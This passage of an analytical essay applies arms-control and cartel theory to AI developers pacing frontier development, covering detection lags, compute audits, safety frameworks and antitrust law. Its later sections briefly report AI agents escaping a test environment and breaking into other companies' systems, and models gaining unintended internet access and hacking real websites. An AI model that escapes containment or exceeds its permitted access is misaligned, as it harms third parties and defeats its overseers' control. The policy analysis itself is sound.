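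Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A state could make itself transparent enough that cheating would gain it no more than having no deal.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. In the 1930s, Britain similarly resisted inspections for fear that they would show France how weak British forces were.

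The dispute over test inspections also fits. Khrushchev said that Western controls would endanger Soviet security, and foreign inspectors might have helped expose how few long-range missiles he had. His objection doesn't prove that this was his motive, since a government planning to test would have made the same objection.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own secret sites on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. In October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported talks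 on a similar exchange of access.

Coe and Vaynman study arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They show that the conflict over inspections sometimes arose in each of these rivalries, but not that it caused all of that spending. Their model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, which makes deals look easier to sustain than they are.

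### Bargaining by example

Downs and Rocke (1990) studied how states can slow an arms race through actions instead of formal negotiations. Their earlier article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, cites a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. Under this plan, the United States would temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of use, for example by burying half its Minuteman silos under 20 metres of earth. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and would make the change permanent if the Soviet Union did so.

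The article tests such gestures in simulations where each state's best increase in arms is the same whatever its rival does. One strategy, cautious reciprocity, responds to a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. This protects a state against a rival that never intends to slow down, but weakens the signal to a rival that is willing to. The simulated states also misperceive one another's arming, and tacit bargaining becomes almost impossible if this bias is any larger than the article assumes.

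In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later, and neither side inspected the other. But both already had their own reasons to get rid of these weapons, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Soviet Union was breaking up.

A more recent offer by Vladimir Putin failed. He proposed that Russia would keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, for a year after it expired in February 2026 if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of a six-month handshake deal to avoid drastic steps. The United States wanted a better agreement that included China, but by August it and Russia were not discussing one, according to Kommersant's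 *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China, whose arsenal is growing, was never a party to New START, so a two-sided limit had become less attractive to the United States.

### Quiet trenches in the First World War

The closest match to the theory is the spread of informal truces between soldiers, rather than governments, along the Western Front. The political scientist Robert Axelrod examined these truces in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, using Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' letters and diaries. Opposing units in many sectors avoided shooting to kill. Some fired at the same place and time each day so that the other side could take cover.

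The same small units faced each other for weeks, and each noticed a breach at once and could retaliate, often with two or three shots for one. Departing troops explained the local understanding to their replacements. Unintended breaches came from artillery units further back, which the infantry could not control. After one bombardment, a German soldier shouted an apology across the lines and blamed the Prussian artillery. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list such control problems among the uncertainties that complicate cooperation between states.

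Generals on both sides wanted the truces to end, so they ordered raids and demanded prisoners or enemy dead as proof, which soldiers could not easily fake. The raids provoked retaliation, and the truces broke down.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects that this was not a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, a soldier gained nothing by firing, since a shot was unlikely to affect his survival and might expose him to return fire. If so, soldiers kept quiet because it was safest, and the threat of future punishment isn't needed to explain the truces. Axelrod had argued that each unit gained from weakening the one opposite in case a major battle came. A battalion could plausibly gain this way, but a single soldier would gain very little. The retaliation shows that soldiers tried to influence the other side, but it doesn't show that the truces depended on retaliation.

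### Restraint that needs no threat

The present pause in nuclear testing is similarly ambiguous, because two explanations both predict that nobody tests. The United States last tested in 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. One explanation is that each power fears the others would test too. Another is that testing would hurt the leader, which already has the most data. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that new American tests would let other countries catch up.

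They differ when one side believes another has cheated. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small test in June 2020, and President Trump threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". The seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection without the treaty in force (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). In September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled test, the method that had worried negotiators in 1959.

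After the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in 1961, the United States tested again within weeks, so its restraint depended at least partly on Soviet restraint. Britain was reluctant to follow, and its military and atomic scientists did not lobby strongly for tests, according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*. British restraint may therefore have needed little outside pressure.

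States also limit arms for reasons other than escaping a dilemma. Documents from the National Security Archive show that Eisenhower wanted a nuclear test moratorium partly to improve America's image. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought advantage as well as stability in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance against other countries. That would give them a reason to restrain potential entrants as well as each other.

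We cannot measure how much each condition matters from a handful of cases, because patience, detection, noise and entry vary together and there are about as many conditions as cases. As with cartels, eventful episodes are also more likely to be recorded than restraint that nobody broke. The cases can still refute simple claims. The test moratorium shows that hostile powers can refrain from testing for nearly three years without a treaty. The Soviet biological programme shows that a signed treaty can fail to restrain a government that expects its violations to go undetected.

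## What AI developers can see of one another

Anyone can test a released model or photograph a data centre. But outsiders cannot directly see how strong a company's internal models are, or how it divides its computing power between research and customers, and those facts would show whether it is pacing its development. The United States had a similar problem in the Cold War, when its satellites could count Soviet missile silos but the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for about sixteen years.

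### The view from outside

A developer can benchmark a rival's new model the day it is released, but the scores are an unreliable guide to what the rival can do. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 is identical to Claude Mythos 5 except for its safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, won't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and it gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Another developer that tests Fable 5 therefore learns little about how much Mythos 5 could speed up Anthropic's own research.

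Computing power is easier to measure than most inputs to AI, and the United Nations (2025) notes that only a few companies have much of it. Satellite pictures of building sites and news of chip orders can suggest how much a company will be able to do next year, but they don't show what it is doing now. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes an example company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for serving customers. To pace AI development, the company cuts research to 19% and raises the share for customers to 51%. It could do this with the same chips in the same buildings, so satellite pictures would not reveal the change.

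AI developers can learn about one another from people who move between companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Dario Amodei on using this channel deliberately. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. But recruits who do this pass on only what Anthropic wants its rivals to hear.

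Safety reports give more detail, but they arrive late. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition covered events only up to 15 July (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). On that schedule, an event the day after a cut-off date would not appear in a report for four to seven months. The report is also the company's own account, and a trust with the power to request an outside review had not done so.

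### Models in use before release

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March through a leak. RoboRhythms' *Anthropic Built an AI They’re Afraid to Ship. That Should Concern You*, citing Fortune, reports that two security researchers found nearly 3,000 internal files, including draft posts about Mythos, in an unsecured store. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published a system card describing the model's abilities and risks. It gave only a few partners access to the model, for cyber defence.

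The model was a large advance, and the system card described the model's gains as above the previous trend. Anthropic concluded that AI-accelerated research had not caused these gains, but it was less confident in its conclusions about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a shorter known wait before release. On 14 August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The phased rollout began on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Rivals therefore had at least 20 days' notice, but the reports don't show how long OpenAI had been using the model by then.

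Developers sometimes advertise what an unreleased model can do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an "internal frontier model" (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). In September, the same model had produced a proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Rivals could therefore estimate the strength and running cost of a model they could not use, but they did not learn when OpenAI had trained it or how much it was helping OpenAI's researchers.

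Mathematicians on an independent advisory panel asked laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models, because they feared a two-tier system in which the laboratories got ahead of everyone else. If the laboratories complied, rivals would also lose one of their few ways to learn about unreleased models.

Anthropic may never release Model 2 to the public. The August risk report described it as stronger than Mythos 5 and said staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

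Estimates of Model 2's lead depend on the test. On a general capability index, it was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the index understates the lead because Anthropic probably did not give a model meant for internal work a full set of general skills. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic said its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in capability, so even a rival with access to the model might struggle to measure its lead.

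The companies had no agreement to limit the speed of internal development, so none of this was cheating. But the cases show how much a company under such an agreement could do without its competitors seeing.

### How far followers trail

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index in that period came from the United States. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to another Epoch AI comparison. They scored an average of eight points lower on the index, a gap similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

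Both comparisons cover released models. If the leaders use their models internally for six weeks before release and the followers release theirs at once, the real gaps are closer to eight and a half months and five and a half. If followers also hold models back, the real gaps could be smaller. The figures are also imprecise because developers launch models weeks or months apart. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the size of the gap depends on whether one matches a follower's model with the leaders' next model above or below it, or compares smooth lines fitted through both groups.

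A follower's lag is evidence of how long a lead lasts once others can study it, not of how long cheating takes to detect. The Chinese range of four to 14 months matches the range of limits in the earlier lag table only by coincidence. Suppose a cheater has a lead worth 2 a year when its rival finds out, and the lead fades with an average life of four months, the open-weight figure. The longest tolerable detection lag is then 12 months at r = 0.6 and six months at r = 1.1. With an average life of seven months, these limits fall to 11 months and five. Leads from models like Model 2 may fade more slowly, since rivals cannot learn from a model they have never used.

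### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei wants a law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access employees have. The evaluators could see internal models, safety incidents and how AI is used in research, all of which outsiders now learn about late or by accident.

METR, an independent evaluator whose work Fudenberg and Koh cite on the gap between deployed and internal capabilities, proposes a voluntary version of this idea. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three subjects on which developers could share evidence with the public: incidents inside the company, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up its capability growth. The third comes closest to measuring whether a developer is racing.

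METR ran two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. It accepts no payment, but it needs the companies' cooperation. It lists 15 model evaluations since 2023 and did 12 of them in partnership with developers. It did the other three, which covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. An evaluator that depends on invitations would therefore tell American developers little about unreleased Chinese models.

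An evaluator with an employee's access can also miss what employees themselves don't know. In Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. A company could also hide a project by keeping it on systems the evaluator didn't know about.

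### Audited use of computing power

Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips and classify it as capability work or something else, using both AI and human reviewers. Each company would publish each category's share, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Rivals and the public would then see when a company moved its chips into capability work, possibly months before a new model appeared.

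A cheater could leave some jobs out of the log or label capability research as safety work. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that capability work is hard to define crisply and say they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal. Shares can also mislead when a company is growing. If its total computing power doubles in a year, a 20% share provides as much computing power as a 40% share did before. The auditor would need to check the total as well as how it is divided. Even then, better algorithms could speed up progress without changing the figures.

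Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also from the AI Futures Project, suggest a way to avoid arguments over which research counts as safety work. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and at least 25% on safety work, leaving at most 5% for anything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that did capability research under the safety label would have to hand the results to its rivals.

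Another of their options would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Outsiders would then have nine months to learn about a new model before it could speed up its developer's research. Auditors would have to identify which uses of AI counted as research, and a company could still break the rule by using hidden chips.

### Declared data centres

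The usual proposal for states is that each government declares its large data centres and lets the other side inspect them. Inspectors could count chips and perhaps check what kind of work the chips were doing. The United Nations paper lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things states could verify now or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on this kind of check.

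Inspecting declared sites would not reveal undeclared ones, or improvements in algorithms that let a small site do the work of a large one. Inspection could also reveal too much about a data centre that also serves the military or holds customers' secrets, the same conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, lists the privacy of AI users first among the system's most important properties. The system's design is at an early stage and must still withstand criticism on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

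### Who receives the information

An evaluator who finds a breach and tells only the government does not help rivals punish it. The government could fine the company or stop a training run, but restraint would then depend on law rather than on the rivals' expectations of one another. If the government did nothing, the other companies might not know whether the evaluator had found no breach or the government had decided to ignore one.

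Tacit restraint depends on rivals learning whether each developer is holding back. An evaluator could publish only whether each company was pacing. Published compute shares give rivals more information, but also reveal how much effort a competitor is putting into research. In inspections between states, the inspector works for the rival state, so findings reach that state sooner, since nobody has to decide whether to pass them on. But inspections also give the inspected state more reason to refuse than the other two methods do.

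### Observed lags and tolerable ones

The lag formula gives a maximum lag of 4.4 to 13.9 months, depending on r and on whether the cheater keeps a lead worth 1 a year. Mythos Preview's internal launch came a month before the leak and six weeks before its system card, and both gaps look short by comparison. But the lag in the formula starts when a developer begins to race, well before a model is ready for use, and ends only when rivals have sped up in response.

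Suppose a company races for six months before a new model enters internal use, and its rivals need three months to respond. Suppose also that companies publish audited compute shares every quarter and the audit takes a month.

| How rivals find out | Longest wait for news | Total lag including response |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, as with Mythos Preview | 7 months | 10 months |
| System card, as with Mythos Preview | 7.4 months | 10.4 months |
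| Periodic risk report | 10 to 13 months | 13 to 16 months |
| Quarterly audited compute shares | 4 months | 7 months |

When r = 0.6 and there is no lasting lead, the limit is 13.9 months. The leak, the system card and the compute disclosures would meet it, but the slowest risk reports would not. Only the compute disclosures would meet the limit of 8.1 months when r = 0.6 and a lead is worth 1 a year, or the limit of 7.6 months when r = 1.1 and there is no lead. None would meet the limit of 4.4 months when r = 1.1 and there is a lead. The compute disclosures do better mainly because they can reveal the shift towards racing rather than the finished model.

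The figures in months are not very reliable. If racing alone yielded 9 a year instead of 5, the limit at r = 0.6 would fall from 13.9 months to 5.8, and nobody knows which yield is closer to the truth. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the cheater benefits from the first day of secret racing. In the earlier example, where a secret lead yielded nothing until discovery, cheating became worthwhile only after 12 to 20 months. The formula also assumes that the news is unambiguous, but news of a strong internal model is ambiguous.

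The direction of the effects is more reliable. Earlier detection helps sustain restraint, except when a cheater's lead is so large and lasting that rivals cannot punish it. Whether internal models already give their developers such a lead depends on how much those models speed up research. Anthropic reported signs of such acceleration in August 2026, but outsiders cannot measure it independently.

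## What AI developers have said and done about slowing together

Earlier detection helps only if developers share some idea of what counts as a breach. The leading companies publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, and some of these precautions depend on what rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind is vaguer in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar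 ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally ruled out training more dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that pledge with a promise to delay a dangerous model for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. In June, it said it would expect to slow down or pause if compliance could be verified and other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

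| Promise | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards, but still stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | It may not adopt them either |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer has a significant lead | It stops delaying |
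| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other leading developers verifiably slow down | It slows down or pauses |

Only OpenAI's condition is precise enough for outsiders to tell when a rival has met it. But it covers only safeguards on released systems, so a rival could race internally without triggering it. OpenAI's response would also barely hurt the rival, because OpenAI is not allowed to add much risk and must remain the more careful of the two. The clause therefore lets OpenAI depart from its own rules without giving rivals much reason to keep theirs.

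Anthropic's June promise addresses mutual restraint but doesn't define "slow down" or "at or near the frontier". Unlike a trigger strategy, it also doesn't start with pacing, so two companies that had both made this promise could each keep racing while waiting for the other to slow down. The February promise restrains only a clear leader, so it would have no effect in a close race.

### From January to November 2026

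In January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. By June, Anthropic was calling for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, it was the first leading laboratory to do so explicitly.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

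John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such common knowledge could give developers the assurance they need to slow together if they face a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by racing alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, and that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

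The other leaders responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman also promised access for outside evaluators. None of these leaders announced a speed or a date.

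On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future models. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

### Objections from three directions

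David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his AI czar until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. In a post quoted in Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told them not to ask for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that if they did not slow down voluntarily, their proposals would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

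Sacks's challenge is a poor test of sincerity. In the pacing game, a developer that prefers mutual pacing to mutual racing still loses by pacing alone, so its refusal to go first is not evidence that it would break a joint arrangement. The challenge is fairer to the four companies as a group, since nothing in the game stops them from pacing together without the government. The law might stop them, though, and Sacks invited them to agree while opposing the waiver that could protect an agreement.

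The Chinese government rejected the proposal. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing called the appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, which gave Chinese officials reason to see the plan as a way to keep China behind. Trump also refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Amodei, the two governments have nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

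The AI Futures Project makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei's plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

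Amodei's own figures support part of this objection. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI found an average lead of seven months. If the leaders develop at half speed and their followers at full speed, that lead disappears after 14 months, and the leaders have delayed the frontier by seven months. If the leaders choose a different speed, the slowdown lasts for a different time, but the delay can never exceed the lead. A lead of 6 to 12 months is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei hopes for, except at the top of that range, where it would allow one year.

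The result could change if followers that learn from the leaders' models slow down when the leaders do, or if controls on chip exports lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls, and agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

### Did anyone slow down?

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. According to Axios, Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra over its cyber capabilities and called this "pacing". Anthropic had also held models back. The usual run of releases seemed to stop, and *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the moment to a caution flag in motor racing.

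Siegler lists several possible causes:

- **Government vetting.** The White House was planning to vet leading models before wide release. This could delay several companies at once without any understanding between them.
- **Compute and money.** Companies may have run short of computing power, or wanted to cut spending before selling shares to the public.
- **Market position.** Critics suspected that the leaders wanted to make it harder for others to catch up.
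- **Fear.** The companies may have disliked what they were seeing in their own models.

Chance is another candidate. Only a few companies release leading models, usually months apart, so some quiet weeks are to be expected.

OpenAI's stated reason is the best documented, because the company named a specific model and a specific danger. But that reason explains only OpenAI's conduct. Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily in the same month, and the rollout of Astra began on 3 September. The lull was therefore mostly a pause in releases, which is a poor guide to the speed of development. Tacit restraint would require one company to slow down because another had, or to threaten to speed up if another did, and nothing in these accounts suggests that either happened.

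Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

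Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates a much smaller effect, because research continues while pretraining waits:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
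| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

For the six-week delay, the model gives a median of only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimates for the waiting periods have wide uncertainty and assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid automation.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could answer the question if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

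Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. They should have fallen if investors had thought the delay would make Anthropic lose its position. This is weak evidence that pacing alone harms a developer less than the pacing game assumes, since the same essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

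### Agreeing to pause under competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification. Agreements between rivals to limit output are normally among these, and a pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

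Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety as one. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

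The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told, and pause work on similar models until the problem has been investigated and fixed. Felstead compares several versions:

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
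| Shared auditor | Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | Companies commit to one another | High |

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also the best evidence that rivals have made an agreement. Parallel restraint, in which each company slows down after watching the others without exchanging promises, breaks no law. But the companies must settle what counts as slowing, and what counts as a breach, without discussing either. Nearly all the cartels in the historical record needed meetings to do that, and carmakers that met to hold back pollution controls ended up facing competition authorities.

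Public statements can also create legal risk, because courts may infer an agreement from parallel conduct combined with other evidence. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow improvements to competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers.

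*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's argument that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint relies on no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief's confirmation that the three laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had by then spent some weeks working together.

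The suit's claims are allegations, and working together on safety is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the public signals that tacit restraint would depend on.

The companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had said in September, giving a personal opinion, that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

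An antitrust exemption may not be necessary for everything the companies want to do. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether ordinary principles can already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Felstead favours clearer guidance from the authorities, but says the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

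### Developers outside the September declarations

Any restraint among the four companies would have to survive competition from others. Several of today's important developers did not exist six years ago:

| Developer | Founded | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Former OpenAI staff |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 2023 | Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Chinese hedge fund; released its R1 model in January 2025 |
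| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Chinese start-up; develops the open-weight Kimi models |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI |

Two of these companies, Anthropic and Musk's, were among the four that endorsed pacing in September 2026. If these two cases mean that a serious entrant reaches the front about once every two and a half years, μ is 0.4 in the earlier entry formula, and the longest tolerable detection lag at r = 0.6 falls from 13.9 months to 8.3. Two cases are little evidence for a rate, and the formula assumes that an entrant ends all restraint. Musk's support for pacing suggests that some entrants would join instead. The signatories of the July letter also include Schulman at Thinking Machines and a chief scientist at another newer company, Inherent.

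Open-weight models make entry easier because newcomers can start from someone else's work. David Sacks said that Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor had both built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 before training it further on their own data, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Restricting such models would slow entrants, but critics already accuse Anthropic of wanting restrictions for commercial reasons. A pact among American companies would also not bind Chinese developers that publish their weights.

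Microsoft and Amazon seem less eager to lead. Siegler reports that both chief executives have said they can accept others being at the frontier. Each company has large investments in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it gains little when one lab takes business from the other. But both companies still have teams building advanced models, and they could catch up more easily if the frontier moved more slowly.

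### What the statements reveal

A chief executive who says they would pace if everyone else did is claiming to prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. In the pacing game, this means C is greater than P, which is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The need for monitoring depends on whether the company would gain by racing while others paced, and the statement is consistent with either answer.

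A developer can sincerely fear disaster, want everyone to slow down, and still race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at 15 to 25%. In the first section's example, a developer that races alone at those odds still has an expected payoff of 3.75 to 4.25, compared with 3 from mutual pacing. The commenter adds that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks its rivals would be more careless with the lead.

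Commercial motives are just as hard to rule out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. That does not explain why companies that were behind also supported one, although Musk's company earns money by supplying Anthropic with data-centre capacity. Public alarm gave all of them another motive. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the only way to avoid harsher rules written by others.

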